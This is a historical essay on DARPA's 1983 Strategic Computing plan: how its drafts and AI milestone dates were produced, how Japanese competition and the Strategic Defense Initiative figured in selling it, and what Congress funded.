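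Conway took a team, most of them from IPTO, to the Virginia offices of BDM, a contractor preparing a proposal to provide support services for the program. They narrowed the list of AI topics, strengthened the military applications and made the prose livelier. When Kahn returned, he found the result "punchy" and "inflammatory."

The plan still had no timelines or milestones, and Conway lacked the expertise to write them. Under pressure from Cooper, Kahn agreed to supply them if the plan named neither him nor Conway as its author. Roland and Shiman attribute this condition to embarrassment and jealousy. Kahn may also not have wanted his name on a schedule he had argued against.

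Kahn then asked specialists around the country where their fields could be in five or ten years with appropriate funding. He wanted them to be ambitious without promising the impossible. Most belonged to the community DARPA already supported. DARPA coordinated their predictions and combined them into the charts.

Cooper demanded the AI dates, researchers estimated them, and Kahn collected the estimates, all within a few weeks before 28 October 1983. The dates had some expert judgment behind them, which readers could not have seen from the calculations in the plan. But the researchers' forecasts assumed that the money would arrive, and many of the researchers could hope to receive some of it.

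The coordination probably changed their answers as well. A year earlier, Kahn had ranked language interfaces as more ready for development than speech, and speech as more ready than vision. The final plan drops this ranking and sets the first dated objective for all three in fiscal 1986.

| | September 1982 | May 1983 | October 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Six years | Ten years, in two phases | About ten years |
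| Cost | $648–730 million over six years | $689 million for the first phase | About $600 million over five years |
| Main AI topics | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Military applications | Mostly in a later program | Pilot's assistant, battle management and underwater vehicle, mainly in the second phase | Pilot's associate, battle management and land vehicle, from the first year |
| Dates | Order of starting work | Chips and computers | Chips, computers, AI and applications |

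DARPA now presented the program as technology pull, but Kahn kept some of what he wanted. A broad base of machine intelligence technology stayed at the top of the pyramid, above the military applications. DARPA also warned readers that the timelines were not a closed PERT chart and that it would adjust them as opportunities arose.

Kahn lost the argument over how to present the program, but in its first years the money still went largely where he wanted. In May, he had set aside $130.5 million of $689 million, or 19 percent, for applications. The October rewrite gave them 16 percent of the budget for the first three years. The two figures cover different periods, and DARPA expected the share to rise later, but the rewrite did not turn the early program over to weapons. In fiscal 1984, universities received 43 percent of the program's spending, well above the limit Kahn had offered in May.

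### Which dates were for Congress?

The plan would have included some dates even without pressure from Congress. DARPA's managers had been used to setting milestones for their contractors since Heilmeier was director, although his successor, Fossum, was less enthusiastic about them. The 1985 and 1987 milestones for parallel computers look like this sort of date. They were near-term hardware goals that a manager could check by counting processors before deciding whether to renew a contract.

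The AI objectives for 1986 and 1988 could serve a similar purpose, though less well because their wording is so loose. They could also help Cooper get academics to deliver.

Dates in the 1990s were much less useful to a manager in 1983. Cooper had promised to leave in July 1985, before the first AI objective was due. He told DARPA that its staff generally had to leave after three or four years, so few of the people who set a 1992 objective would probably still be there to enforce it. The later dates helped computer designers and vehicle builders plan around each other, but for that they needed only an agreed order of work, which DARPA could have kept in an internal document. In a public plan, the dates served mainly to assure outsiders that the spending would produce a vehicle, a pilot's associate and a battle management system.

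But Cooper may not have needed to promise weapons by set dates to persuade Congress. In 2007 he said he had had about as easy a time with Congress as any DARPA director. Congress also gave the agency money in broad categories, and DARPA could shift funds within them.

But one of his examples suggests why dates and weapons helped. Members of Congress were so excited by DARPA's work on space-based lasers that they kept asking whether 20 or 40 percent more money would get a laser into orbit sooner. They were responding to a weapon they could picture and a date they could move up. Congress may have been easy to persuade partly because Cooper knew how to present a program to it. He never asked it to fund Kahn's first draft, so we can't know whether it would have.

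### One application for each armed service

The final plan included an autonomous vehicle for the Army, a pilot's associate for the Air Force and a battle management system for the Navy. *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes them as "intended to appeal to the military services." The change from an underwater to a land vehicle fits this description, since an underwater vehicle would naturally have gone to the Navy.

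The change to a land vehicle also made technical sense. DARPA wanted the vehicle to advance research on computer vision, and a camera is much more useful on land than in dark or cloudy water. DARPA could therefore have preferred a land vehicle even if the Army had had no supporters in Congress.

DARPA's criteria for choosing applications also mix technical reasons with reasons concerning its relations with the military services. DARPA listed eight criteria and said it had weighted them, but did not give the weights. Most concern the technology, such as whether an application would produce new engineering knowledge or provide a stable place for experiments. The others concern the services. DARPA wanted all three services to help carry out the work, and it looked for existing military programs that could contribute equipment and experienced people so that it would not have to pay for them.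 It also considered how likely each application was to get the new technology into use by the services.

Cooper told DARPA in 2007 that the military services regarded its budget as money taken from them. A service could sign an agreement to take over a DARPA project and then say it had no funds, and DARPA could do nothing. He recalled that the Navy had refused to adopt a laser system for communicating with submarines, even though experiments had shown it was feasible. For Strategic Computing, DARPA planned to use the services as its contracting agents, share costs with them and train their personnel. A service that had helped build a system would be more likely to pay for it later and less likely to oppose its budget in the meantime.

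Roland and Shiman think DARPA had little to fear from rivals in the Pentagon, because those rivals saw its budget as separate from their own. This fits poorly with Cooper's memory of resentment, but he was speaking about DARPA in general, and a military service could resent the agency's budget without attacking one modest program.

DARPA gave each service a system, but not necessarily the one it most needed. None of the eight criteria required a service to have asked for the application. According to Roland and Shiman, neither Kahn nor Cooper listened very carefully to what the services wanted. Robert Everett, a veteran of military computing who sat on the Defense Science Board panel, thought the armed forces needed a better understanding of their problems more than they needed powerful computers.

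### How reliable are the accounts?

Roland and Shiman began their history in the early 1990s under a DARPA contract. The head of the agency's computing office wanted them to rely mainly on interviews with him and his colleagues, but they insisted on using documents too. A later head of the office decided to end the contract because he feared that a favorable history would look like a whitewash and that DARPA's enemies would use an unfavorable one. Shiman then left the project, and Roland finished the book without DARPA's money. The book is often critical of the agency, so the contract does not seem to have made the historians lenient.

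A bigger concern is that their evidence documents Kahn's side much better than Cooper's or Conway's. They interviewed Kahn four times, drew on two earlier interviews with him, and received his comments on their draft. They interviewed Cooper once and Conway twice. Conway brought stacks of papers to a meeting but would not let them look, saying she had signed a confidentiality agreement when she left DARPA. The story of the hospital visits also depends on Kahn's memory of what Adams told him about Cooper's orders.

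The book also has slips. One chapter puts Kahn's hospital stay in August 1983 and another in September. Roland and Shiman credit Buffalano with a chart from May 1983 but say he joined DARPA in April 1984. He worked for BDM between his government jobs and may have helped from outside. These errors do not affect the order of the drafts, which comes from the documents themselves.

The drafts are good evidence of what changed but weaker evidence of what their writers thought. DARPA veterans warned the historians that they could not take any of the program's documents at face value, because each was written to suit its audience. When Kahn called his program "engineering development" in May 1983, he was writing for Cooper, so he may not have changed his mind about research.

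Cooper's 2007 interview gives his motives in his own words, but he gave it long afterwards and for the agency's own record. He said that building up basic research had been one of his main interests at DARPA, whereas Roland and Shiman's book portrays him as impatient with academic studies and eager for products. The early budgets partly support his account, since most of the money went to the technology base, but they don't show whether he wanted that or accepted it to get Kahn's cooperation.

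## How did Japanese competition figure in the pitch, and what did Congress pay?

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year government program to develop computers with human-like intelligence. The name refers to generations of computer electronics, which Roland and Shiman count as vacuum tubes first, then separate transistors, then integrated circuits. By the late 1970s American companies could put a whole processor on one chip. Japan proposed to pack its chips far more densely and use the extra computing power for AI.

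The Japanese project depended on software as well as chips. According to The New York Review of Books, the Japanese hoped to combine new computer designs with a programming language, created mainly by French and British researchers, that expressed knowledge in logical form. The computer would draw conclusions from huge stores of facts very quickly. Expert systems already did this on a small scale, so Japan and DARPA were relying on much the same idea. The Japanese also pursued "data flow" computers, in which each instruction runs as soon as its inputs arrive rather than in a fixed sequence. Americans had developed that idea but had not yet tried it in practice.

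Cooper thought that Japan mainly wanted machine translation, because its language put it at a constant disadvantage in dealing with the West. John McCarthy, the AI pioneer who created Lisp, pointed to a broader motive in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), a draft for the magazine Reason. He wrote that many people, including many Japanese, felt that Japan's industrial success had relied too much on imported science, which hurt its self-respect and its technological independence. If the project was meant to fix that, it was odd that it started with a European programming language and an American computer design.

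### Did Japan cause the program or help to sell it?

Kahn had made a growing budget a condition of taking over IPTO in 1979, two years before Japan's announcement. The Pentagon's interest also predated the announcement. In the summer of 1981, a Defense Science Board study listed seventeen technologies that might improve American weapons tenfold, ranking machine intelligence eighth and supercomputers ninth. George Heilmeier, who had been hard on AI as DARPA's director, chaired the study.

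Japan could still have affected the size and timing of what Kahn proposed. He took his idea to Cooper in the autumn of 1981, just as the Japanese were presenting their project. Roland and Shiman call this a coincidence, but they also list Japan as one of three influences on Kahn's thinking, along with his faith in computers and his belief that several fields were ready for large advances. Nilsson also describes concern about Japan as part of the background to Kahn's planning. Because the two events were so close together, their order doesn't show whether Kahn would have proposed such a large program without the Japanese project.

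By September 1982 he was certainly using Japan to justify the plan's size. His first draft called for new spending that would reach $225 million a year, nearly three times IPTO's 1982 budget. He called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field." Japan had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade, and he argued that it planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology and wanted to lead the world in computing by the 1990s.

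The comparison with memory chips is weaker than it looks, because a memory chip is a standard product, and a company can win the market by making it cheaply and with few defects, which Japanese manufacturers did very well. In 1982 nobody knew how to make a machine that could understand a scene or a conversation, so there was no product yet for them to manufacture better. This difference reassured some Americans at the time. Roland and Shiman judge that the United States was clearly ahead in virtually every important part of computer research and development. But it had lost its lead in memory chips, and Japan's success there already alarmed people in the military.

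Cooper came to believe that the Fifth Generation project was no major threat to the United States, but he saw it as a useful argument for getting new money. However, he told the historians this in the 1990s, after the project's ten years were over, when it was easy to say that he had never been very worried. His superior, Richard DeLauer, seems to have taken the project more seriously. Cooper could therefore use a fear of Japanese competition that people above him already felt.

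The best evidence that the argument about Japan was replaceable is Kahn's second draft, of May 1983, which presented the Soviet Union instead of Japan as the foreign rival that made the program necessary. Kahn now wanted $689 million for the first phase, exactly the midpoint of his earlier estimate. If Japanese spending had determined how much the United States needed to spend, changing the rival should have changed the sum, or at least required a new argument for it.

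Japanese competition still probably encouraged Kahn to think on a larger scale in 1982, and it gave Cooper a reason to listen. But the wish for more money came first, and Kahn could keep the same program and price after he stopped using Japan to justify them.

### How the alarm reached Washington

Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, did much to spread alarm about Japanese competition. "I got on the horn and started screaming," he recalled. He wrote to the presidents of computer companies, went to see the Defense Science Board and began working with Cooper and Kahn. He feared that the Japanese would take American research and get to market first. MIT had depended on IPTO's money since the 1960s, so he also stood to gain from a new DARPA program.

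Industry responded partly because of him. Early in 1982 William Norris, chairman of the computer manufacturer Control Data, called a meeting of eighteen industry leaders, who founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Researchers from competing companies would work together there on computer design, software and chip packaging. MCC opened in September 1983 with nineteen member companies and spent $300 million over the next eight years. American industry had therefore responded to Japanese competition before DARPA published its plan, and many of MCC's founding companies did not want government money and the bureaucracy that came with it.

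MCC weakens the argument that the country needed DARPA to compete with Japan. But it did little for university research, which Kahn most wanted to protect. He could reasonably argue that companies would fund only work that produced results within a few years. That is a good argument for funding universities, but it doesn't depend on Japanese competition.

The warning reached a wider public in 1983 through the book *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World*, by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck. Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor, was a leading builder of expert systems. The American Institute of Physics, in an account of the supercomputer debate, summed up his message as a warning that the United States could beat Japan but lacked the resolve. Dertouzos went further and told Newsweek that another Pearl Harbor was waiting to happen.

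Feigenbaum also testified to a House committee in June 1983. He knew the subject as well as anyone, but he had helped found Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two young AI companies that later won Strategic Computing contracts. He may have been both right and sincere, but Congress was hearing about the Japanese threat from people whose laboratories and companies would receive much of the money spent in response.

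Other witnesses made similar arguments in hearings unrelated to Strategic Computing. On 14 and 15 June 1983, two energy subcommittees heard scientists and research directors discuss their need for large computers, as recorded in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computers and their role in energy research* (1983). Some argued that companies needed to cooperate on general research so that the country could stay competitive with Japan. The subcommittees also wanted to know whether federal involvement helped or hindered computer development.

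The full committee took up supercomputers that November, a few weeks after DARPA finished its plan. Its chairman, Don Fuqua of Florida, said that Japan was "threatening our entire computer industry." According to AIP, the American industry then accounted for 85 of the 87 most powerful computers operating outside the communist countries, so Fuqua was worried about losing a large lead. His remark is the clearest sign that an influential member of Congress took the Japanese threat seriously.

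Concern about Japan in Fuqua's committee is weaker evidence about DARPA's budget, because the committee dealt mainly with civilian science and agencies such as NASA. DARPA's money went through the armed services committees and the defense appropriations subcommittees. Concern could spread from one committee to another, since all their members voted on the final bills, but Fuqua could not fund DARPA himself.

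Most supercomputers did arithmetic for scientists. Cooper told Congress in June 1983 that such machines were of little use to the military and that he wanted computers for "symbolic processing," meaning work with words, objects and rules. A country could lead in one kind of computer and lag in the other, so the count of 85 out of 87 is weak evidence of who was ahead in AI.

The two kinds were easy to confuse, and DARPA's wording sometimes blurred the difference. Kahn had put "Supercomputation" in the title of his first draft, and Cooper later spoke of "supercomputers with reasoning ability." A member of Congress who had heard that Japan was about to overtake the United States in supercomputers could easily conclude that Strategic Computing was the answer.

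The press sometimes made the connection to Japan for DARPA. *U.S. Challenges Japan in Planned ‘New-Generation’ Computers* (Science News, 18 June 1983) announced a contest with Japan four months before DARPA issued the plan. The headline does not name DARPA but probably refers to its program, because DARPA subtitled the plan "New-Generation Computing Technology" in October. If so, the label was in use for the program two months before Lynn Conway arrived to rewrite the document.

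### Japan drops out of the written plan

DARPA does not mention Japan anywhere in the legible text of the plan, including the management chapter, the conclusions and the appendices. Some charts in the Pentagon's archived copy are too faint to read, but they are timelines for laboratory work and probably don't mention Japan either.

DARPA addressed economic competition in more general terms. It promised several times that the program would increase the nation's "economic strength" as well as its security, and it warned readers not to underestimate the civilian benefits. It wanted companies to build the new technology into their own products and planned to let them protect their trade secrets and patents. It expected to leave most of the basic technology unclassified, and argued that relying on industry would help keep information from leaking out of "the US industrial base." That would have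 made sense as a precaution against Japanese companies, though it could equally apply to Soviet spies.

DARPA comes closest to acknowledging the Fifth Generation project in the last appendix, where it says it had reviewed related programs "within the United States and abroad" and compiled a list of them. It didn't print the list or the program descriptions. Many entries concerned companies' private work or classified military programs, so DARPA restricted them to people with security clearances and a need to know. The Japanese project was public and would have been an obvious entry, but the appendix doesn't show whether it was included.

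The stated reason for the program changed several times in eighteen months:

| Date | Document or occasion | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| September 1982 | Kahn's first draft | Competition with Japan |
| May 1983 | Kahn's second draft | The Soviet Union |
| June 1983 | Cooper's testimony | The military's need for computers that can reason |
| October 1983 | The published plan | Larger enemy forces and unpredictable battles, with economic benefits |
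| Early 1984 | Cooper's testimony to the House Armed Services Committee | Control of complex weapons in fast-moving wars |

The trade newspaper Electronic News reported the last of these in March 1984. Newman (1984), in *Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84*, copied the article to an online discussion group on AI and added his own comments. According to the article, Cooper told the committee that the new machines might have up to 10,000 times the computing capability of existing ones. He said they would understand spoken English, interpret television images and help commanders predict the results of their decisions, and that the future balance of military power "could well depend" on using such computers to control advanced weapons. The article does not mention Japan.

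Officials talked of "wars by computer" that the side with the better technology would win. This puzzled Newman. Soviet computing was notoriously backward, so he wondered who the other side was supposed to be. The only foreign country that the program's supporters described as a serious rival in computing was Japan, an American ally.

In its plan, DARPA assumed that American forces would have to hold off larger ones, and it wanted intelligent machines to make up for the difference in numbers. This argument justified the program even if no other country was working on AI. It also didn't depend on the Soviets having good computers, which explains why Kahn could use the Soviet Union as a rival in a computing proposal.

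One likely reason for the change is that DARPA was part of the Defense Department, which had been under pressure since the Mansfield Amendment to show that its research had military uses. A plan to protect American computer companies from an ally would have raised the question of why the Pentagon should pay for it, when the Commerce Department or the National Science Foundation might have seemed a better home. A pilot's associate had an obvious military use, so it clearly belonged in the Defense Department.

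Newman thought the military emphasis was a real change. He wrote that supporters of DARPA's computing research used to say that what was good for the Pentagon was good for the commercial market, but the agency now wanted machines aimed specifically at military uses. Someone disagreed in a reply inserted in his post, arguing that earlier research, such as work on understanding images, also had military targets and still helped civilian industry. Perhaps, the reply said, only the military's boldness had changed. The early budgets support this view, since most of the money went to general technology that companies could also use.

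DARPA kept talking about Japan to audiences that cared about it. Roland and Shiman report that when Cooper, Kahn and Conway presented the program to computer researchers, they talked first about support for laboratories and the technology base, then about staying ahead of Japan, and last about products for the military. The historians also say that Cooper connected the program to congressional worries about Japan, though he may have done this mostly in private conversations or with members outside the armed services committees. The plan and the reported 1984 testimony contain the case he was willing to make publicly for a defense budget.

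### Did Japan's ten years become America's?

The Japanese project and the American plan were both supposed to last about ten years, but the drafts give little evidence that DARPA copied the length. Kahn wrote the first draft eleven months after Japan's announcement and used Japan to justify the program, but he proposed only six years, ending in fiscal 1988. He lengthened it to ten years in May 1983, in the same draft in which he replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the justification.

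He also had reason to lengthen it because the extra years made room for the second phase, in which DARPA would build the military applications that Cooper wanted. The eight to ten years that DARPA later allowed for a new research community also fit a program of about that length.

Japan may still have had some influence on the ten-year timeline. Kahn called the program "a fifth generation activity" in that May draft, so he had Japan's project in mind. Ten years may also have seemed normal to readers who had been hearing about Japan's ten-year program since 1981. But no known DARPA document says that the agency chose ten years because Japan had.

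The individual dates look even less like a response to Japan's schedule. Japan's ten years, counted from October 1981, would end in October 1991, at the start of fiscal 1992. DARPA set its final vision and speech objectives for fiscal 1992 and its final language objective for fiscal 1993. An agency trying to finish first would be unlikely to schedule its most impressive results for the year after its rival was due to finish. Kahn's original six-year program would have suited a race much better.

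Japan may have had more effect on what DARPA planned to build. In his May draft, Kahn wanted to simulate a data flow machine with 100 processors by 1986, and he noted that the Japanese had taken up this technology. He also set targets for "logic machines," computers designed to draw conclusions from stated facts. They could draw 10,000 conclusions a second in 1983, and he wanted 100,000 by 1986 and 100 million by 1990. Japan hoped to build similar machines. Even here, it is hard to separate competition from shared enthusiasm, because researchers in both countries were reading about the same ideas.

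### What Congress provided

The evidence on requests and funding is uneven, and only for fiscal 1984 do a planned sum and a reported one match:

| Fiscal years | What DARPA wanted | What is known about the funding |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $50 million | Electronic News gave $50 million as the current level in March 1984 |
| 1985 | $95 million | The newspaper reported the request while Congress was still considering it |
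| 1986 | $150 million | A deficit-reduction law passed in 1985 disrupted the program |
| 1984–1988 | About $600 million | No matching five-year total |
| Whole program | No total in the plan | About $1 billion spent between 1983 and 1993 |

Electronic News prematurely reported in a headline that Strategic Computing was "to get" $95 million, when Cooper was still asking the House committee for the money. The figure is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon supported DARPA's plan for a second year, but not that Congress did.

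DARPA could shift funds within the broad categories that Congress approved, so it may be hard to say exactly how much Congress appropriated for Strategic Computing in any year. A member of Congress might vote for DARPA's whole budget without taking a position on the pilot's associate or the vision program. Spending on Strategic Computing also depended on DARPA's own choices, so a change from one year to the next did not necessarily come from Congress.

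By a rough calculation, the $1 billion total is not far from what DARPA had planned, although inflation would have made the later dollars worth less. DARPA estimated that it would spend $600 million in the first five years, and it expected spending to peak in fiscal 1989 and 1990. If it had spent about $150 million in each of those two years, $100 million would have been left for the last three, when it expected spending to fall quickly.

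The timing of the funding probably caused more trouble than the total amount. DARPA wanted spending to triple in two years and expected the technology base's share to peak in fiscal 1987 and 1988. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings deficit-reduction law came just before that peak. It ended the rapid growth of Reagan's defense budgets, and Roland and Shiman say it also disrupted Strategic Computing. A billion dollars spread over the decade might not have produced the chips and vision programs by the time the vehicle needed them.

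The figure may also overstate how much research was new. Roland and Shiman describe the billion dollars as an addition to IPTO's existing computing budget. This helped make the program popular, because no laboratory had to lose funding to pay for another's. But they also say that DARPA moved some researchers' existing work to Strategic Computing funds. A vision project that moved to those funds in 1984 would count as part of the new program even if its researchers did the same work as before.

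### What did members respond to?

The AI dates cannot have influenced Congress's early interest in the program. DARPA first told Congress about it in April 1983, while Kahn was still working on his second draft, and Cooper testified in June. Researchers did not estimate dates for speech, vision and language until the weeks before 28 October. Fiscal 1984 had already started by then, though Congress may still have been settling the appropriation, as it often did late in the year.

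The schedule could have mattered more for fiscal 1985, when DARPA wanted almost twice as much money. But in the Electronic News account of his testimony, Cooper described what the computers would do without saying when. He supported his case with recent results, including a DARPA system that could understand a limited set of spoken commands and answer in a synthetic voice, and chips that DARPA had made with a finely focused beam of charged particles instead of the usual stencils. The short article may have left out the dates, and a committee's staff could find them in the plan.

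The best-supported answer is that Congress paid for weapons and military uses, because these dominate Cooper's reported case to a committee that helped decide DARPA's budget. But his case shows what he thought would persuade members, a view he had held since 1982. Their questions to him would be better evidence of what they wanted. The best-known exchange from these years, with two skeptical senators, was about missile defense.

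Japan clearly worried some members, especially Fuqua, and it probably made Congress as a whole more willing to spend money on computers. The surviving evidence does not show any member of the armed services or appropriations committees supporting Strategic Computing because of Japan, or asking whether a computer could recognize 10,000 words by 1992.

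## What part did the Strategic Defense Initiative play?

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called for a defense that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete." The resulting research program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as Star Wars. According to an official statement published by the Reagan Library (2025), its purpose was to give a future president and Congress, "possibly in the early 1990s," the technical knowledge to decide whether to develop such a defense. In a 1993 article reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023), two former SDI directors put the program's cost at $30 billion. That is about thirty times what DARPA spent on Strategic Computing over the same decade.

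DARPA first told Congress about Strategic Computing three weeks after the speech. The two programs had similar names, and Cooper worked on both. Many people concluded that one existed to serve the other. The order of events comes mainly from Roland and Shiman:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn 1981 | Kahn proposes a large increase in computing research |
| September 1982 | Kahn finishes his first draft |
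| 23 March 1983 | Reagan gives his missile-defense speech |
| April 1983 | DARPA tells Congress about Strategic Computing |
| May 1983 | Kahn finishes his second draft, "Strategic Computing and Survivability" |
| 28 October 1983 | DARPA issues the plan |
| 8 December 1983 | Reagan signs the appropriation act in which Congress approves the program |
| 1984 | A separate SDI office takes over missile-defense research, including some of DARPA's |

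### What existed before the speech

Kahn finished his first draft six months before Reagan's SDI speech. The draft already included the program's main subjects, its approximate cost and a pilot's assistant, so none of these can have come from SDI.

Cooper also had a budget motive unrelated to missiles. He told Norberg in 1993 that Congress had twice refused to increase DARPA's basic research budget. In the autumn of 1981 he decided to start a large, visible program aimed at military problems and to pay for it from category 6.2, exploratory development. He told university researchers that DARPA could then spend a fraction of the money on basic research and "no one will see it." This doesn't fit easily with his 2007 recollection that he had little trouble with Congress, though members may have resisted basic research while welcoming almost everything else.

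He traced other parts of the program to his earlier work and to the Air Force. As director of NASA's Goddard center, he had backed an engineer who designed a large parallel computer in about a year and a half, which persuaded him that such machines were practical. The pilot's associate interested him because the fighter that became the F-22 would have one pilot and an enormous number of sensors. He and DeLauer agreed to try to get AI into it. SDI plays no part in his account of why the program began. He was speaking ten years later, but Kahn's 1982 draft supports his order of events.

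### Missile defense in the plan

DARPA brought up missile defense in the plan's chapter on military needs, while discussing machines that act without a human operator. It noted that commanders worried about what such machines would do as peace turned into war, when the rules for opening fire might change quickly. It called defense against nuclear missiles "an extremely stressing example." The system would have to react so fast that the military would probably have to rely almost completely on automation, even though the decisions would be complex and the circumstances unpredictable.

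In the passage, missile defense is an example of a general problem. DARPA did not choose it as one of the three applications. The opening chapter describes future autonomous vehicles on land, at sea and in the air, but not in space. In the executive summary, DARPA promises new methods of defense against "massed forces," which could make a major war less likely. This description fits a conventional war against a larger army much better than a nuclear missile exchange.

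The battle management application did involve space. According to Roland and Shiman, the carrier group's system would need signal processing in orbit. Its chips would be made of gallium arsenide, a faster alternative to silicon, and would run at 200 megahertz on very little power. Roland and Shiman also give a figure of about ten million rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Their wording is unclear, but this is presumably the dose the chips had to survive, since a few hundred rads can kill a person.

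DARPA had funded gallium arsenide since the 1970s, and the plan intended such chips for a naval commander's use. They would also have been useful for missile defense, which helps explain why people connected the programs. In May, Kahn had justified the chips by the need for electronics that could survive the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, which explains "Survivability" in the title of his second draft. DARPA dropped the word from the title in October. If Reagan's speech did turn the program toward nuclear war, its influence had weakened by the time DARPA published its dates.

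### Where the name came from

Kahn's 1982 title did not contain the word "strategic." Cooper claimed to have named both Strategic Computing and the Strategic Defense Initiative, and Roland and Shiman date both names to the same period, after Reagan's speech. The claim rests on Cooper's word, and it is unclear which name he thought of first, but he was in a position to choose both. He recalled in his interview with DARPA spending two or three months after the speech discussing missile defense with Weinberger, and Kahn was writing his second draft in those months.

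In the Pentagon, "strategic" usually suggested nuclear weapons and the defenses against them. DARPA had a Strategic Technology Office, whose work interested the missile-defense community, and a Tactical Technology Office for battlefield programs. By that division, Strategic Computing's scout vehicle, fighter pilot's assistant and carrier group command system were mostly tactical. In 1984 DARPA ran four of the program's application projects outside IPTO, two in the tactical office and only one in the strategic office.

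"Strategic" can also mean important to the nation in the long run, which suits a program meant to strengthen both the economy and the armed forces. Cooper may have liked the word because it covered both meanings. A member of Congress who was enthusiastic about missile defense could associate it with that goal, while a computer scientist could read it in the broader sense.

By July 1984 Cooper had begun to say "Strategic Computing Program" instead of "Strategic Computing Initiative." Roland and Shiman attribute the change to budget politics. In Washington an "initiative" meant new money, and the word invited Congress to ask for new results. Cooper also wanted to show that the start-up phase was over. Nothing indicates that he was trying to distance the program from SDI, although the new name did make the two programs sound less alike.

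### What Cooper said in public and in private

Cooper knew missile defense well from the 1960s, when he studied how radar could tell a warhead from a decoy as both fell through the atmosphere, in a DARPA-funded program. Shortly before Reagan's speech, he helped pay for a study by the president's science adviser, George Keyworth, on whether a defense against Soviet missiles was feasible. Cooper told DARPA that the results were "clearly" negative, but that after the speech the study vanished and Keyworth's office became wildly enthusiastic.

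Roland and Shiman report that, in private, Cooper and DeLauer did not believe SDI could work and feared that it would take money from better programs. Cooper was more positive in 2007, when he said that the Pentagon had made real progress toward a goal it "always admitted was pretty far out there." But he still thought that a defense against the whole Soviet arsenal had been many years, perhaps decades, away.

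He defended the president's program in public, and Roland and Shiman say that he linked it to Strategic Computing more than once in testimony to Congress. This is good evidence that he saw some advantage in the connection, or at least no harm. It is weaker evidence that missile defense was the purpose of Strategic Computing, because he also linked Strategic Computing to Japan when that suited his audience.

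Cooper's best-known public defense of SDI went badly. In 1984 he and other officials appeared before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, where Paul Tsongas of Massachusetts and Joseph Biden of Delaware asked about attacking Soviet missiles while their engines were still burning. Because that stage is so short, the senators asked how long the United States would have to decide whether to fire, and whether anyone could inform the president in time for him to make a real decision. Cooper dismissed the question as hypothetical. When they persisted, he called Tsongas's argument spurious and suggested that Biden was turning the hearing into a "carnival." Biden replied that Cooper had convinced him: "I don't want the program in the hands of a man like you."

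Cooper had a point, since SDI was still research and nobody had designed the system yet. But DARPA had raised nearly the same problem in its own plan, where it expected missile defense to depend almost completely on automation. The senators were asking what that would mean for the president, and Cooper could have answered without knowing the design.

The exchange was about SDI, but it also hurt Strategic Computing. Members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group of researchers worried about nuclear war, decided they did not want Cooper running that program either.

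### Did SDI bring money or take it away?

Roland and Shiman call the evidence for a connection "circumstantial but impressive." Besides the timing, the names and Cooper's testimony, they point to an official study of SDI's feasibility. James Fletcher, the former NASA administrator who had recruited Cooper to run Goddard, chaired the study and devoted a whole volume to computing. That volume shows that SDI needed better computers, but not that DARPA started Strategic Computing to supply them.

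The speech may still have helped DARPA get money. It made advanced military technology a presidential priority just as Cooper was taking his program to Congress, where members were already enthusiastic about space-based lasers. But defense spending had begun growing two years earlier, and Strategic Computing would have benefited from that growth without SDI. A close tie to missile defense would have helped little inside the Pentagon, where so many officials opposed SDI that the White House gave it a separate office to protect it.

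Some critics suspected that the Pentagon was hiding part of SDI's cost in Strategic Computing, but this is unlikely because the program was so small. Officials found that missile-defense research across the government already came to $1.6 billion, and they added $400 million to reach $2 billion, a figure that seemed large enough to match Reagan's rhetoric. Strategic Computing had $50 million in fiscal 1984, or 2.5 percent of that total.

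The known transfers went from DARPA to the missile-defense office. Cooper's job included finding the Pentagon's missile-defense projects and estimating when their technologies would be ready, and he moved as many of DARPA's as he could to the new office. He told Roland and Shiman that he "dumped" the projects there because they would not succeed in his lifetime. In December 1984 the Defense Science Board panel endorsed missile defense as a use for the new computers, but DARPA had already handed that work over.

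Strategic Computing also lost its gallium arsenide work, a substantial part of the early program. DARPA spent $49.1 million on Strategic Computing in fiscal 1984, and 29.8 percent of it, about $14.6 million, went to microelectronics. Most of the microelectronics money went to pilot production lines for gallium arsenide chips, so those lines cost more than all the AI research that year, which received about $6.4 million.

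The transfer of the gallium arsenide work to SDI is hard to call simply a loss for Strategic Computing. Cooper was proud of the work, and he said in 2007 that it passed "naturally" to SDI, which had more use for chips that could survive in space. It isn't clear whether the money for the production lines went with it. If the money stayed, the transfer may even have left more for computers and AI.

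### How far did SDI affect the dates?

The transfer of projects cannot have influenced the plan's dates, because DARPA had already published them, but it could have made some of them harder to meet. Cooper said that gallium arsenide was inherently about five times faster than silicon. DARPA estimated that the autonomous vehicle's vision system needed at least 250 times the speed of the best conventional computer, so even if the new chips had succeeded completely, parallel computing would still have had to supply a factor of 50.

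SDI did take over one piece of work that had dated targets, the production of gallium arsenide chips. In his May draft, Kahn wanted the production lines to turn out 100 wafers a week, and he set 1987 as the date for chips with about 6,000 logic elements or 16,000 units of memory. These manufacturing goals had no direct counterpart among the objectives for vision, speech and language.

If SDI influenced the schedule as a whole, it most likely did so through the plan's ten-year length. Kahn extended his program from six years to ten only two months after the speech, and the final AI objectives fell at about the time SDI hoped to be ready for a decision. But he needed the extra years to build military applications, none of which was for missile defense. SDI also aimed only to decide in the early 1990s whether to build something, while DARPA was promising working capabilities.

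The dates for individual AI objectives show even less influence from the Strategic Defense Initiative. A missile-defense system would have to track thousands of fast objects and pick out the warheads among them, but DARPA set no AI objective for that task. Its AI objectives followed the needs of the three applications. Kahn's target of a trillion signal-processing operations a second by 1990 is a closer match, because missile defense depends on sensors, but radar, sonar and the vehicle's cameras also need signal processing.

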